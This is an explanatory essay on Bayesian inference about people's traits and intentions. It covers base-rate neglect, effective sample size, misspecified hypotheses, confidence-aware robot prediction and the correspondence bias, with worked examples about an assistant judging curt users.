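Tversky and Dale Griffin tested how well people combine a base rate with new evidence. They told 40 Stanford students about coins that land on one side three times in five, without saying which side. The students knew the prior odds that a coin favoured heads and saw the results of ten spins. When the prior was only 10%, seven heads justified a 36% probability that the coin favoured heads, but the median answer was 60%. When the prior was 90%, the students gave answers that were too low. Five heads and five tails favour neither side, so the answer should have stayed at 90%, but the median was again 60%. The students gave the spins more than twice as much weight as the prior. They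 took some account of the prior, but giving it only partial weight isn't enough when judging whether an agent has a rare intention.

### Twenty messages from one conversation

Messages from one conversation are rarely independent, like the three curt ones written under one deadline. The effective sample size is the number of independent observations that a set of related observations is worth. Let ρ be the correlation between any two messages in the same conversation, after allowing for the user's own long-run average. If each message has a variance of σ², the variance of the average of n messages is:

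$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\,\bigl[1+(n-1)\rho\bigr]$$

The average of independent messages would have a variance of σ² divided by their number. Setting the two equal gives the effective sample size:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

With 20 messages and a ρ of 0.3, this is 20/6.7, so the messages are worth about 3 independent ones. Extending the conversation to 100 messages would raise that only to 3.26, and no number of messages could be worth more than 1/ρ, or 3.33. Spreading the messages across several conversations helps much more, provided that the conversations are independent of each other. Five conversations of four messages each are worth about 10.5 independent messages, and 20 conversations of one message each are worth 20.

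Suppose that 16 of the 20 messages are curt. If an observer with a flat prior treats them all as independent, its 95% interval for the user's rate of curt messages runs from 0.58 to 0.92, so it is nearly certain that she is curt most of the time. If it instead uses a common approximation and scales the record down to 2.4 curt messages out of 3, the interval runs from about 0.26 to 0.97, which is wider than the interval from five independent messages.

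The observer can't estimate ρ from this one conversation, because it has nothing to compare the conversation with. It has to estimate ρ from other users who have had several conversations, or assume a value. At a ρ of 0.1, the 20 messages would be worth about 7 independent ones, and at 0.5 they would be worth about 2.

The figure of 3 applies only to her long-run rate, and the assistant can still be quite confident that it should keep its replies short for the next ten minutes. Her average behaviour over many occasions matters for judging whether she has a lasting trait at all.

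### Strength and weight

Some experiments find that people are overconfident when they judge from small samples, and others find that people infer too little from large ones. In *The Weighing of Evidence and the Determinants of Confidence* (2012, a reprint of a 1992 paper), Griffin and Tversky explain both results by arguing that people base their confidence mainly on the strength of evidence, which is how extreme it is, and not enough on its weight, which is how much of it there is or how credible it is. For example, a glowing letter of recommendation from someone who barely knows the candidate has high strength but low weight.

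In Tversky's earlier version of the paper, 16 students judged coins that land on one side three times in five. Both sides were equally likely to be the favoured one. If h is the number of heads, t the number of tails and n the total, Bayes' rule gives:

$$\log \text{odds} = n \times \frac{h-t}{n} \times \log\frac{3}{2}$$

Here n is the weight and (h − t)/n is the strength. They count equally, because n cancels out and only the difference between heads and tails matters. Three heads and no tails are therefore exactly as good evidence as ten heads and seven tails. The students didn't treat them that way:

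| Heads and tails | Share of heads | Correct probability that the coin favours heads | Median answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 and 0 | 100% | 77% | 85% |
| 10 and 7 | 59% | 77% | 59.5% |
| 5 and 0 | 100% | 88% | 92.5% |
| 19 and 14 | 58% | 88% | 60% |

Across all 12 samples, strength influenced the answers almost six times as much as weight did. The overconfidence in small samples was at most eight percentage points, while the underconfidence reached 28 points for the sample of 33 spins. A student with this habit would learn too little from a slight tendency in a long record, as well as too much from a short run of curt messages.

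In *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021) suggest that people know in which direction to revise a belief but are unsure how far, so they revise too much after weak signals and too little after strong ones. They tested this in abstract experiments, a naturalistic experiment, sports betting markets and financial markets. They use "strong" differently, to mean how far the evidence as a whole ought to move a belief. By that measure, 3 heads out of 3 and 10 out of 17 are equally strong signals, but the students' answers to them were 25 points apart. The newer account therefore can't entirely replace the older one.

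People in the coin experiments also looked at how well the evidence fitted the hypothesis they were considering and paid little attention to how well it fitted the alternative. This habit matters for telling anger from hurry. Fifty students had to decide between two types of coin after 12 spins. In one version, the coin landed heads either 60% or 50% of the time. Seven heads justify a probability of 54% for the 60% type, and the median answer was 55%. In the other version, the alternative type landed heads only 25% of the time. The same seven heads justify 95%, but the median answer rose only to 65%.

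Considering only one explanation can cause overconfidence. Tversky mentions an experiment in which people tested whether someone was an extrovert by asking what she would do to liven up a party. Almost any sensible answer fits an extrovert, and the people who asked became fairly confident that she was one. Similarly, an assistant that considers only whether a user is angry is liable to overlook the possibility that the user is in a hurry.

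### How well people predict each other

Dunning, Griffin and colleagues (1990), in *The overconfidence effect in social prediction*, ran five studies in which participants predicted how a particular peer would respond to various situations. Each item offered two possible responses, and participants gave a probability with every prediction. Some participants predicted the behaviour of a fellow student they had just interviewed, and others predicted their roommate's (Open Textbooks for Hong Kong, *Overconfidence*, 2016). The researchers scored the predictions against the peer's own responses.

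Participants were overconfident in all five studies, about roommates as well as strangers. According to *The Psychology of Judgment and Decision Making*, confidence exceeded accuracy by roughly 10 to 15 percent across this research and a companion paper, which together covered more than 10,000 judgements by participants about their own and others' behaviour. In one study, Dunning and colleagues let participants bet on either their prediction or a chance event, to check that the stated probabilities reflected what they believed.

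The overconfidence was worst when a prediction went against the base rate, which is how often people in general give a response. For example, participants predicted whether the person would choose a free subscription to *Playboy* or to the *New York Review of Books*, and the researchers told them that 68% of earlier respondents had preferred *Playboy*. A participant might still predict the *Review* because the person had seemed bookish in the interview. Tversky reports that participants were "massively overconfident" when they predicted responses that at most a quarter of people give, and slightly underconfident when they predicted responses that at least three-quarters give.

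Tversky and Griffin ran an experiment to compare people's predictions about themselves and about someone else. Students who didn't know each other interviewed one another for five minutes, then predicted their own and the other person's moves in a computer game in which each player chooses to co-operate with a partner or take advantage of her. The students were 84% confident and 81% correct about their own moves, but 83% confident and only 68% correct about the other person's. They predicted themselves better because they had some idea of their own intentions. Tversky's explanation for why they were almost as confident about a stranger is that five minutes can create a vivid impression, which is strong evidence with little weight.

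Knowing someone longer doesn't reliably make people's confidence match their accuracy. In *Confidence and Accuracy in Person Perception* (1997), Swann and Gill studied dating couples. One partner filled in questionnaires about sexual history, self-esteem, abilities and favourite activities, while the other predicted the answers and rated their own confidence. Average confidence was about 80% on every questionnaire. Confidence was almost unrelated to how accurately people predicted their partner's pattern of answers, except on the self-esteem questionnaire, where the correlation was .53. People who were more involved in the relationship were more confident on all four questionnaires but not significantly more accurate on any. Swann and Gill also cite Stuart Oskamp's 1965 study of clinical judgement as direct evidence that confidence can grow without accuracy. Clinicians in that study became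 increasingly confident in their impressions of clients while their accuracy stayed low.

There are two reasons to read these results with care. First, a set with many trick questions will make almost anyone look overconfident. Griffin and Tversky tried to avoid this in another study by asking 111 undergraduates about events in the following two weeks, such as football results, and still found an average confidence of 77% with 62% correct. Second, *Being Rational and Being Wrong* argues that even rational people can often be expected to be miscalibrated, so researchers would have to work out how much miscalibration is rational in a given test before blaming people for the rest. This matters less to a company whose assistant is right 68% of the time when it claims 83%, since users will get the wrong treatment either way. But the company still needs to know what caused the gap, because lowering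 every stated probability by 15 points would be a mistake if the cause was an unusually hard set of cases.

Tversky notes that people's overconfidence shrinks greatly or disappears when they estimate how many of their answers are right overall, instead of rating their confidence in each one. An AI system could similarly check its confidence about one user against how often its past judgments have been right.

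### Are population priors stereotypes?

If an observer shrinks its estimate of one person towards the average of other people, it judges her partly by what they did. Critics can fairly call this stereotyping, particularly when the average is taken over a group such as women, older users or accountants.

Every estimate needs a prior. Even a flat prior is an assumption about people, and often a poor one, because it gives the same probability to a user being curt in under 10% of her messages as in 45% to 55% of them. A prior can also protect people. In the example of the stolen files, only the low base rate keeps the observer from treating thousands of honest employees as probable thieves.

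General knowledge of people also helps in predicting an individual. Swann and Gill compared each person's answers with predictions that a randomly chosen person of the opposite sex had made about someone else. The average correlations were between .24 and .49 on the four questionnaires, compared with .51 to .59 for real partners' predictions. So a good part of what looked like knowledge of a partner was knowledge of what people are typically like. This supports a prior based on people in general, or perhaps on men or women in general, but doesn't show how much knowledge of a narrower group would add.

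The objection is strongest for narrower groups. In the earlier example, one user in ten was habitually curt and a curt message had a likelihood ratio of 4. Suppose that one in five accountants is habitually curt. After one curt message, the probability is 50% for an accountant and 31% for anyone else. If the assistant records "habitually curt" whenever the probability reaches 50%, then 20% of the accountants who aren't habitually curt get this label after a single message, and no one else does. The probabilities are already perfectly calibrated in both groups, so better calibration wouldn't remove this unfairness.

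A defender of group priors can reply that a prior may inform a probability without justifying an assertion. The assistant may privately estimate a 50% chance that the accountant is habitually curt, and use this to decide whether to offer a short answer first. But it should not tell her or her manager that she is a curt person, or record that in its permanent memory. One message and a job title don't support that claim, so asserting it would be over-inference.

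An observer can test whether an assertion depends on the group by repeating the calculation with the prior for all users. After one message, this lowers the accountant's probability from 50% to 31%, so the estimate depended heavily on her job title. After three independent curt messages, the probability is 94% with the group prior and 88% with the prior for all users, so the conclusion now rests mainly on her behavior.

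The reply works less well for actions. If the assistant gives accountants shorter answers from the start, it treats them differently because of their job, even if it never says anything about them. How much that matters depends on how much a wrong guess would harm the person and whether she can easily correct it. A short answer with an offer of more detail does her very little harm. For the same reason, the company could ask all 5,085 employees who triggered the export signal to confirm their requests, but it couldn't suspend them on a 1.8% probability.

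## Why can more evidence make a machine more certain without making it right?

An observer can count every piece of evidence correctly and still become nearly certain of something false. Bayes' rule compares only the hypotheses on the observer's list. If all of them are wrong, more evidence moves the observer's confidence towards whichever one fits the evidence best.

Suppose a writing assistant suggests edits to a user's documents and has two hypotheses about her. H₁ is that she wants a thorough editor and accepts 80% of suggestions. H₂ is that she wants a light touch and accepts 30%. Half of the assistant's suggestions are grammar edits, of which she accepts 90%, and half are tone edits, of which she accepts 40%, so she accepts 65% overall. Neither hypothesis distinguishes grammar edits from tone edits.

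Each acceptance multiplies the odds in favour of H₁ by 0.8/0.3, and each rejection multiplies them by 0.2/0.7. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition. If she accepts 130 of the first 200 suggestions, and each decision is independent of the others, the evidence adds this much to the log-odds:

$$130\,\ln\frac{0.8}{0.3}+70\,\ln\frac{0.2}{0.7}\approx 127.5-87.7=39.8$$

Starting from even odds, the assistant now favours H₁ by about 200 quadrillion to 1. Yet H₁'s forecast of 80% is 15 points too high overall and 40 points too high for edits to tone. After 2,000 suggestions at the same rate, the log-odds would be about 398, but the forecasts would still be wrong by the same amounts.

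### The least bad hypothesis

The winner in such a contest is the hypothesis with the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence from the truth. For a yes-or-no behaviour with true rate p and predicted rate q, this is:

$$D(p\,\|\,q)=p\ln\frac{p}{q}+(1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-q}$$

The divergence is 0.061 for H₁ and 0.260 for H₂. The difference, about 0.2, is how much each suggestion adds to the log-odds on average. The log-odds keep growing no matter how badly the better hypothesis fits.

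With these two hypotheses, the assistant favors H₁ if the user accepts more than about 56% of suggestions and H₂ if the user accepts fewer. It assigns 99.98% probability to H₁ for a user who accepts 116 of 200 suggestions, and 99.99% to H₂ for one who accepts 108. Chance alone could easily produce that gap of eight, since the standard deviation for each user is about seven acceptances. The assistant would therefore treat two nearly identical users in opposite ways and be almost certain about both.

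The assistant can catch this by checking how well the hypothesis it favors predicts the whole record. H₁ predicts 160 acceptances out of 200. A user whose true rate was 80% would have less than a one-in-a-million chance of accepting 130 or fewer, so the assistant has good reason to doubt H₁ even though H₂ is worse. But the assistant becomes confident well before this check reveals the problem. After 20 suggestions and 13 acceptances, it is already 98% sure of H₁, while a user with a true rate of 80% would accept 13 or fewer about 9% of the time, so the result is only weak evidence against H₁.

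A longer list of hypotheses helps up to a point. If the assistant allowed any rate from 0 to 1, it would soon estimate her rate at about 65%. Its overall forecast would then be right, but its forecasts would still be 25 points too low for grammar and 25 points too high for tone. Bobu and colleagues point out that even a complex set of hypotheses may leave something out, and that an observer that keeps rebuilding its list to fit new data may overfit to the most recent observations.

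### When several explanations fit everything

In misspecification, the truth is missing from the machine's list of hypotheses. In non-identifiability, the truth may well be on the list, but other hypotheses give exactly the same probability to everything the agent could do. No evidence can then change their relative odds, just as curt messages couldn't show whether the sender was angry or in a hurry.

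Suppose Janice chooses tea over coffee every day when both are within easy reach. She may like tea and reliably choose what she likes, dislike tea and reliably choose what she dislikes, or have no preference and follow a habit. The second explanation sounds absurd, but it fits her choices as well as the first. In the Boltzmann model, only the product of β and utility affects behaviour, so reversing the sign of both leaves every probability unchanged.

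Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann turned this into a general argument in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018). They explain a person's behaviour with a reward, which is what she wants, and a planner, which is how she turns what she wants into actions. For any reward, some planner would produce the observed behaviour. Behaviour alone therefore can't rule out any reward, even if the observer sees what the person would do in every possible situation.

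Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring the simplest explanation doesn't help either. Some very simple explanations are useless, such as that a person is perfectly rational and wants to do exactly what she does, or that she wants nothing and merely follows rules. A realistic account of her values and weaknesses is probably more complicated, so a preference for simplicity would tend to count against it. They conclude that the observer needs assumptions about people that it can't get from their behaviour.

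Modest assumptions can greatly narrow the possible explanations of Janice's choices. If the observer assumes that people choose what they want more often than what they don't, it can rule out that Janice reliably picks the drink she dislikes. If it also assumes that she is about equally competent at similar tasks, it can learn about β by watching her do something whose purpose it already knows. For example, if a guest asks for coffee and Janice goes to make it, how reliably she brings coffee is evidence about β. The observer can then use that evidence to interpret what she chooses for herself.

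Neither assumption is certain. Janice may take more care over a guest's drink than her own. The argument is a sound warning about relying on behaviour alone, but practical systems also use assumptions, so their conclusions depend on how good those assumptions are. A bad assumption can turn non-identifiability into misspecification by ruling out the true explanation. The observer can then become certain of a false one.

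Explanations that fit equally well also make the same predictions as long as nothing changes. An observer that only needs to predict which jar Janice will reach for tomorrow can ignore whether she likes tea or reaches for it out of habit, but the difference matters if the observer is going to buy her a present.

### Predicting an agent in a new environment

In the medical example from Bellot and colleagues, an observer couldn't predict an AI system's choice in a new setting from its past behaviour. More broadly, they aim to calculate how much such an observer can predict, given some strong assumptions. They assume that the system acts as if guided by a causal model of the world and chooses the option with the best expected result according to that model. They also assume that the system's beliefs about what each option does in the familiar environment are correct, and that the observer can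 measure results on the system's own scale and has seen every option tried.

In the familiar setting, 40% of patients naturally have the blood pressure that the drug gives everyone in the new setting. Of the two treatments, A gives a good result in all of these patients and B in half of them. The uncertainty comes from the other 60%. The records don't show how either treatment would work for them at that blood pressure, so the system could believe anything from no good results to all good results. Its expected success rate is therefore between 0.4 and 1 for A and between 0.2 and 0.8 for B, which gives the earlier range of −0.4 to 0.8.

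Suppose instead that 90% of patients had that blood pressure naturally, and that A still helped all of them and B half. The expected success rate would then be at least 0.9 for A and at most 0.55 for B, so the observer could be sure the system would choose A. Predictions are more reliable when the new setting resembles situations that were already common in the old one. Observing the system in several environments also helps, because each can narrow the range further.

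Bellot and colleagues then relax the assumptions one at a time:

| What the observer assumes about the system or the new setting | Possible gap between A and B |
|---|---|
| Correct beliefs, and a known change in blood pressure | −0.4 to 0.8 |
| Beliefs that may be slightly wrong (a total variation distance of up to 0.1) | −0.55 to 0.88 |
| Pursues a proxy that registers at least 90% of the good results | −0.64 to 0.82 |
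| Blood pressure will change in some unknown way | −1 to 1 |

In the last row, the observer learns nothing from past behaviour, however much there is. Partial knowledge of the change can help. If the observer knows that the share of patients with high blood pressure will rise from 40% to 90%, but not why, the range is −0.55 to 1.

The observer may also want to know what the system intends. Under one definition, the system is fair if it expects that a person would have fared the same had she belonged to another group. Bellot and colleagues prove that observing the system's behaviour can never show that it intends to be unfair in this sense, or that it is even close to fair.

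These results are about AI systems, and people often don't meet the assumptions behind them. For example, Janice might avoid coffee because she is wrong about how it affects her sleep. An observer that assumed her beliefs were correct would get a narrower range of predictions than was justified.

### Estimating β while watching

As a practical remedy for misspecification, roboticists have treated β as unknown. Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018), in *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions*, applied this to a small drone flying through a room where someone is walking. The drone's model predicts that she will walk straight to a known goal. If she steps around a coffee spill that isn't in the model, her movement looks irrational. Fisac and colleagues therefore use β to measure how well the model currently explains her movement, rather than how rational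 she is.

The method works as follows:

1. The drone keeps a list of about ten possible values of β, from low to high, with a probability for each.
2. When she takes a step, it calculates how likely that step was under each value. A step straight towards the goal is likeliest under a high β, and a step away from it is likeliest under a low one.
3. It updates the probabilities with Bayes' rule. Between updates, it moves them slightly towards equality, so that old steps gradually count for less.
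4. It predicts where she will go under each value of β and averages the predictions. When β is probably low, this spreads them over more of the room.
5. It plans a new path that keeps the estimated risk of collision below a limit, set at 1% in this system.

A simplified version in which β is either 5 or 0.5 shows how fast the estimate can change. Suppose a step towards the goal is worth 1 more to her than a sidestep. She then takes the better step 99.3% of the time if β is 5 and 62.2% of the time if it is 0.5. If the drone starts with even odds on the two values, five steps towards the goal raise the probability that β is 5 to 91%, and the drone predicts a 96% chance that her next step will also be towards the goal. If she then takes one sidestep, these figures fall to 16% and 68%. If β had been fixed at 5, the drone would still predict a 99.3% chance of a step towards the goal.

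Regaining confidence takes longer than losing it. A sidestep is 56 times as likely under the low value, while a step towards the goal is only 1.6 times as likely under the high one. Without the gradual forgetting in step 3, she would have to take nine steps towards the goal to make up for one sidestep. The imbalance suits a drone, because a needless detour is much less harmful than hitting someone.

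Fisac and colleagues tested the method on recordings of 48 walks by 16 people. They replayed the recordings to a simulated drone that estimated β and to others whose β was fixed at 0.05 or at 10. All three did about equally well when the walker went straight to a goal in the drones' model. When the walker had to avoid a spill missing from the model, the drone that estimated β almost always kept a safe distance and arrived sooner than the other two, which came closer to the walker. When the walker headed for a goal missing from the model, all three kept similar distances, but the drone that estimated β was several seconds faster.

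The test was limited because the people in the recordings couldn't react to the drone. The two fixed values were also extreme, so the test doesn't show how well a sensible middle value would have done.

### Collisions and lost seconds

Later studies applied the idea to cars. In *Safety Assurances for Human-Robot Interaction via Confidence-aware Game-theoretic Human Models*, Tian, Sun and colleagues (2021) designed a safety monitor that takes over from a robot car's planner when a collision looks possible. The monitor prepares only for moves that are reasonably likely under its model of the other driver, because preparing for everything the driver could physically do would be safe but would interrupt the planner constantly. When β falls, the monitor prepares for more moves.

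Each test consisted of 20 simulated interactions. When a simulated driver at a roundabout held his controls constant, as a distracted person might, a version of the monitor that ignored model confidence had a collision rate of 25%, while the version that estimated β had no collisions. With a driver who behaved as the model expected, the version that estimated β overrode the planner for 4.7 time steps on average, compared with 23.3 for the worst-case monitor. With the distracted driver, the averages were 41.7 and 42.1, so this version became about as cautious as the worst-case monitor when the model failed.

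The observer still needs time to notice that its model is wrong. In *Analyzing Human Models that Adapt Online*, Bajcsy, Siththaranjan and colleagues (2021) calculated the shortest time in which a robot could become 90% sure of this if the person moved in the most revealing way possible. The robot expected a person in a bookshop to walk to the door, and received an observation about every 0.45 seconds. The shortest time ranged from 0.9 to 2.72 seconds, or two to six observations, depending on where she started. Near the door, she could reveal the mistake at once by walking away from the door. In a cramped corner, every available move was also a plausible start of a walk to the door. The robot also took longer to detect the mistake if it began with high confidence in its model.

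In *Online Update of Safety Assurances Using Confidence-Based Predictions*, Nakamura and Bansal (2022) used β to adjust a neural network that predicts how other drivers will steer and accelerate. When the network predicted badly, their method increased the variance of its predictions, up to 33 times. In one simulated case, a driver made a U-turn from the rightmost lane as the robot car approached at 21 metres per second. With the adjustment, the car detected the possible collision 52.46 metres before the stop line and braked smoothly. Without it, the car detected the danger only at 10.49 metres and crashed despite braking as hard as it could. When a driver ran a stop sign in a second case, the car detected the danger at 47.8 metres with the adjustment and at 5.83 metres without it, and again crashed without it.

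Two extra seconds of warning kept the car safe in both cases. But the researchers picked these cases because the predictor was likely to do badly in them, and they tuned the lowest permitted β by hand until the car was safe in both without being overly cautious. The results show that the method can work with a modern predictor, but not how often it would prevent accidents in ordinary traffic.

### Corrections the robot can't explain

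An observer that learns preferences can use β to decide how much to learn. The household robot of Bobu and colleagues has to do this while someone is pushing its arm, so it has no time to consider every possible objective. Instead, it compares the push with the gentlest one that would have had the same effect on the features it knows about. If it knows only about distance from the table, a push straight down is efficient and produces a high β, while a mostly sideways push produces a low one.

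The researchers also gave the robot examples of pushes that its objectives could and couldn't explain. The robot uses these to estimate the probability that one of its objectives explains a new push, and it changes its objective less when that probability is low.

In one example, a person keeps correcting a robot's arm because she wants the cup upright, but the robot's model includes only distance from the table. With a fixed β, the robot learned a false preference about the table and its movements began to oscillate. When it estimated β, it largely ignored the corrections and moved smoothly.

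It still didn't learn to keep the cup upright. An observer that ignores a person avoids learning something false about her, but she doesn't get what she asked for and may keep pushing harder. The estimate of β is therefore most useful as a signal that the observer should do something else, such as ask her what she wants.

### Careless, or misunderstood?

A low β shows that the observer's predictions are failing, but not why. The person may be careless, or she may be pursuing a goal that isn't on the observer's list. More observations will eventually average out a careless person's mistakes, but no number of them will reveal a goal that the observer can't represent.

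Bobu and colleagues give an example of the second problem. They simulated a perfect demonstration of moving a cup while keeping it away from a person's body, but the robot's model didn't include distance from the body as a feature. The robot spread its belief almost evenly over all its objectives and gave the most probability to the lowest values of β. If it had interpreted β as the demonstrator's rationality, it would have concluded that a perfect demonstrator was acting at random.

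Tian and colleagues found the same thing with cars. In one version of their monitor, the model assumed that drivers ignore each other. When a simulated driver rationally took the robot car's movements into account, β stayed low throughout because the model left out this kind of cooperation. As a result, the monitor overrode the planner almost as often as the worst-case monitor did.

Where the predictions fail can help separate the two explanations. A careless person's mistakes should be scattered, while a missing goal tends to leave a pattern. The writing assistant's user looks rather inconsistent if the assistant considers only her overall acceptance rate of 65%. But she accepted 90 of 100 grammar edits and only 40 of 100 tone edits. Chance would almost never produce such a gap, so her choices follow a rule that both of the assistant's hypotheses left out. The assistant would lose this pattern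 if it summarized her behavior with a single number such as β.

The assistant has to think of dividing the suggestions by type, and there are many other ways to divide them. If it tries enough of them, some will show a pattern by chance, so it should check any pattern on new suggestions. Varied evidence also helps. Bobu and colleagues note that an expressive set of hypotheses can explain almost any single input, so the assistant may notice a missing goal only when no single hypothesis explains many different inputs together.

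Newer systems built on language models can propose hypotheses that no designer listed, which could help with missing goals, but something must still trigger the search. AutoToM, a 2025 system, expands its model when its answer is too uncertain, so a confident wrong answer would not trigger an expansion. The writing assistant had reached 98% confidence after 20 suggestions, so a search triggered only by uncertainty would probably have stopped there.

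### Counting each observation as less than one

An observer that suspects its hypotheses are wrong can also slow down its own learning. A tempered likelihood is an ordinary likelihood raised to a power η between 0 and 1, so that each observation counts as only a fraction of one:

$$\text{posterior odds}=\text{prior odds}\times(\text{likelihood ratio})^{\eta}$$

At η = 1, this is Bayes' rule. At η = 0.1, ten observations move the odds as far as one normally would. Lowering η can also correct for dependent observations. Counting 20 messages from one conversation as 3, as in the earlier example, is the same as setting η to 0.15.

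The drawback is slower learning when one of the hypotheses is right. The table shows the benefit and the drawback for the writing assistant, starting from even odds. The middle column is for the user who accepts 65% of suggestions. The last column is for a different user, who does accept 80%, and gives the number of suggestions it takes for the average log-odds to reach the level that corresponds to 99% confidence.

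| η | Confidence in H₁ after 200 suggestions, when H₁ is wrong | Suggestions needed for 99% confidence, when H₁ is right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Almost 100% | 9 |
| 0.1 | 98% | 86 |
| 0.02 | 69% | 430 |

Even at η = 0.1, the assistant ends up 98% sure of a false hypothesis. At η = 0.02 it remains suitably doubtful, but it would need 430 suggestions to learn what it could otherwise have learned from nine. Tempering only delays the problem, because with η fixed at 0.02 the false confidence still reaches 98% after 1,000 suggestions. To prevent this, the observer would have to keep lowering η as its record grew, and it would then learn very little from new evidence even when its hypotheses were good.

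Lowering β also differs from tempering in that it makes each hypothesis's predictions vaguer, which is why the drone gives a wandering person more room. Tempering leaves those predictions unchanged and only slows the shift of confidence between hypotheses. H₁ still predicts that the user will accept 80% of suggestions, so once the assistant is nearly sure of H₁, its own prediction will be close to 80%.

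An observer could choose η by testing several values on past users and keeping the one that best predicted their later behaviour. That would suit a company whose hypotheses are somewhat wrong about most people, but it would serve individuals less well, because a single η slows learning equally for everyone, including users whom the hypotheses describe perfectly. Estimating β for each user avoids this problem, because the observer becomes more cautious only about users whose behaviour it fails to predict.

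## When does behaviour show a lasting trait rather than the situation?

The office assistant can consider both "busy" and "always like this" and still be unable to choose between them, because three curt messages fit both. The social psychologist Harold Kelley devised a test for such cases, in which the observer compares the behaviour with what the same person does on other occasions and towards other things, and with what other people do in the same situation.

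### Kelley's three questions

*Semantic-based Unsupervised Framing Analysis (SUFA)* (2025) defines Kelley's terms. Consistency is how often a person behaves a certain way over time. Distinctiveness is high if she behaves differently in other, similar situations. Consensus is high if many other people behave as she does. High consistency suggests that the behaviour comes from the person, while high distinctiveness and high consensus suggest that it comes from the situation.

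To judge whether behaviour shows a lasting trait, an AI system has to consider together how regularly the person behaves that way, whether she does so with others, and whether other people do the same. Suppose a user is curt with both the assistant and her colleagues every day, while everyone else in her office writes full sentences. She is probably a curt person. If she is curt with the assistant every day but warm with her colleagues, and other users are just as curt with the assistant, the most likely explanation is that people don't bother to be polite to software. If she was curt only this morning, something that morning probably caused it.

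An assistant usually lacks most of these observations:

| Question | What would answer it | What the assistant usually has |
|---|---|---|
| Is she curt on other occasions? | Her messages from other days | Only this conversation, unless it has a memory |
| Is she curt towards others? | Her e-mails to colleagues | Nothing, since it sees only what she writes to it |
| Are other people curt here? | Other users' messages from the same office and week | Nothing, though the company may have the records |

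The company could fill the last gap fairly easily, which would improve the likelihood ratio. The middle gap is harder to fill, and it limits what the assistant can claim. A long record could show that a user is terse with this assistant, which is all the assistant needs to choose the length of its replies, but not that she is terse in general.

Kelley's test also needs several observations, but people can often identify a cause from one. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) notes that this is partly why newer theories have displaced covariation models like Kelley's, although researchers still accept that people use covariation. An assistant can sometimes identify a cause from one observation too. If a user writes "Boarding now, just the link", the assistant can tell from that message that the user is being curt because they are boarding.

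### Essays written to order

Many experiments suggest that people give the situation too little weight even when they know about it. *The Correspondence Bias* (Gilbert and Malone, 1995) defines this bias as the tendency to infer a person's lasting dispositions from behaviour that the situation can entirely explain. Dispositions include attitudes as well as traits.

In 1967, Edward Jones and Victor Harris ran the best-known experiment on this question. University students read an essay for or against Fidel Castro, supposedly by a classmate. Some were told that the author had chosen which side to argue, and others that an instructor had assigned it. The students then answered ten questions about the author's real opinion, for a total score between 10 (strongly against Castro) and 70 (strongly for him).

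When the author had a choice, the average rating was 59.6 for pro-Castro essays and 17.4 for anti-Castro essays. When the author had no choice, the averages were 44.1 and 22.9. Assigning the side halved the gap, but Jones and Harris thought it should have removed it. Simply Psychology's *Fundamental Attribution Error* describes the same result for speeches, where a coin toss could decide which side the speaker took.

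The second classic is the quiz-master study, which Lee Ross, Teresa Amabile and Julia Steinmetz published in 1977. They randomly assigned students to be questioners or contestants. Questioners wrote difficult general-knowledge questions on subjects they knew, and contestants failed many of them. Contestants and onlookers then rated the questioners as more knowledgeable, even though the role had let the questioners pick the subjects.

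In the same year, Ross named one explanation of such results the "fundamental attribution error". According to this explanation, people believe that situations affect behaviour weakly and dispositions affect it strongly. The correspondence bias is the pattern in people's judgements, and the fundamental attribution error is one proposed cause of it.

### Could the readers have been right?

Walker, Smith and Vul (2015), in *The "Fundamental Attribution Error" is rational in an uncertain world*, argue that the students who read the essays may have reasoned well. Not everyone obeys instructions. In a 1980 study cited in the paper, fewer than 70% of students complied when asked to write in support of a controversial school policy. If some of Castro's fiercest opponents would refuse to praise him, a pro-Castro essay is evidence that its author isn't a fierce opponent.

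Their model adds the push of the situation, s, to the person's disposition, d, on the log-odds scale. If q is the probability of the behaviour, then:

$$\ln\frac{q}{1-q}=s+d$$

This is easy to apply to the office assistant. As before, one user in ten is habitually curt, and with no deadline these users write curtly 80% of the time and others 20% of the time. Suppose that a deadline adds 2 to everyone's log-odds. Habitually curt users then write curtly 97% of the time and others 65% of the time. The table shows the probability that a user is habitually curt after one message:

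| Situation | After a curt message | After a polite message |
|---|---|---|
| No deadline | 31% | 2.7% |
| Deadline (s = 2) | 14% | 1.0% |
| Severe deadline (s = 4) | 11% | 0.7% |

A curt message under a deadline still raises the probability slightly above its starting value of 10%, unless the deadline makes everybody curt. The assistant learns more from a polite message when there is a deadline, because the user was polite despite the pressure.

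Usually the assistant doesn't know whether there is a deadline. Suppose it knows only that 30% of conversations take place under a deadline with s = 2. A single curt message then raises the probability of a lasting trait to 22%, and three in the same conversation raise it to 44%, half the earlier 88% for independent messages.

Walker and colleagues also applied their model to the Castro experiment. They assumed that about 70% of students opposed Castro and that the instruction would make a neutral student comply 88% of the time. These were plausible guesses, because the original experiment hadn't measured either quantity. The model's estimates followed the same pattern as the students' ratings, which shows that a sound reasoner could have given such ratings, but not that the students reasoned soundly.

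Michael Morris and Richard Larrick had tested this more directly in 1995. They repeated the experiment and asked participants to estimate probabilities, such as how likely an opponent of Castro would be to write a pro-Castro essay if forced to. *Reconsidering the “Bias” in “The Correspondence Bias”* (Walker, Smith and Vul, 2022) reports that participants' judgements of the author were consistent with these estimates. That makes the participants coherent, but their estimates may still have been badly calibrated. Someone who underestimates how many people obey instructions can apply Bayes' rule perfectly and still infer too much from an essay.

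Another experiment counts against the idea that people simply neglect situations. In 1982, George Quattrone told readers that the writer of an essay on legalising marijuana already held the opinion it expressed, and asked whether something about the experiment might have influenced the writer. Readers still attributed some of the essay to outside pressure, although the writer's opinion was enough to explain it. Walker and colleagues' model also predicts this, because knowing a person's disposition is rarely enough to determine what they will do.

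The quiz-master study is harder to defend in this way. Because roles were assigned at random, questioners should be no more knowledgeable on average than contestants. A well-calibrated onlooker who knew about the random assignment could misjudge individual questioners, but should give the two groups equal ratings on average over many quizzes. The essays differ because some students might refuse an instruction to praise Castro, so those who comply may like him a little more than average, whereas every questioner can think of some hard questions.

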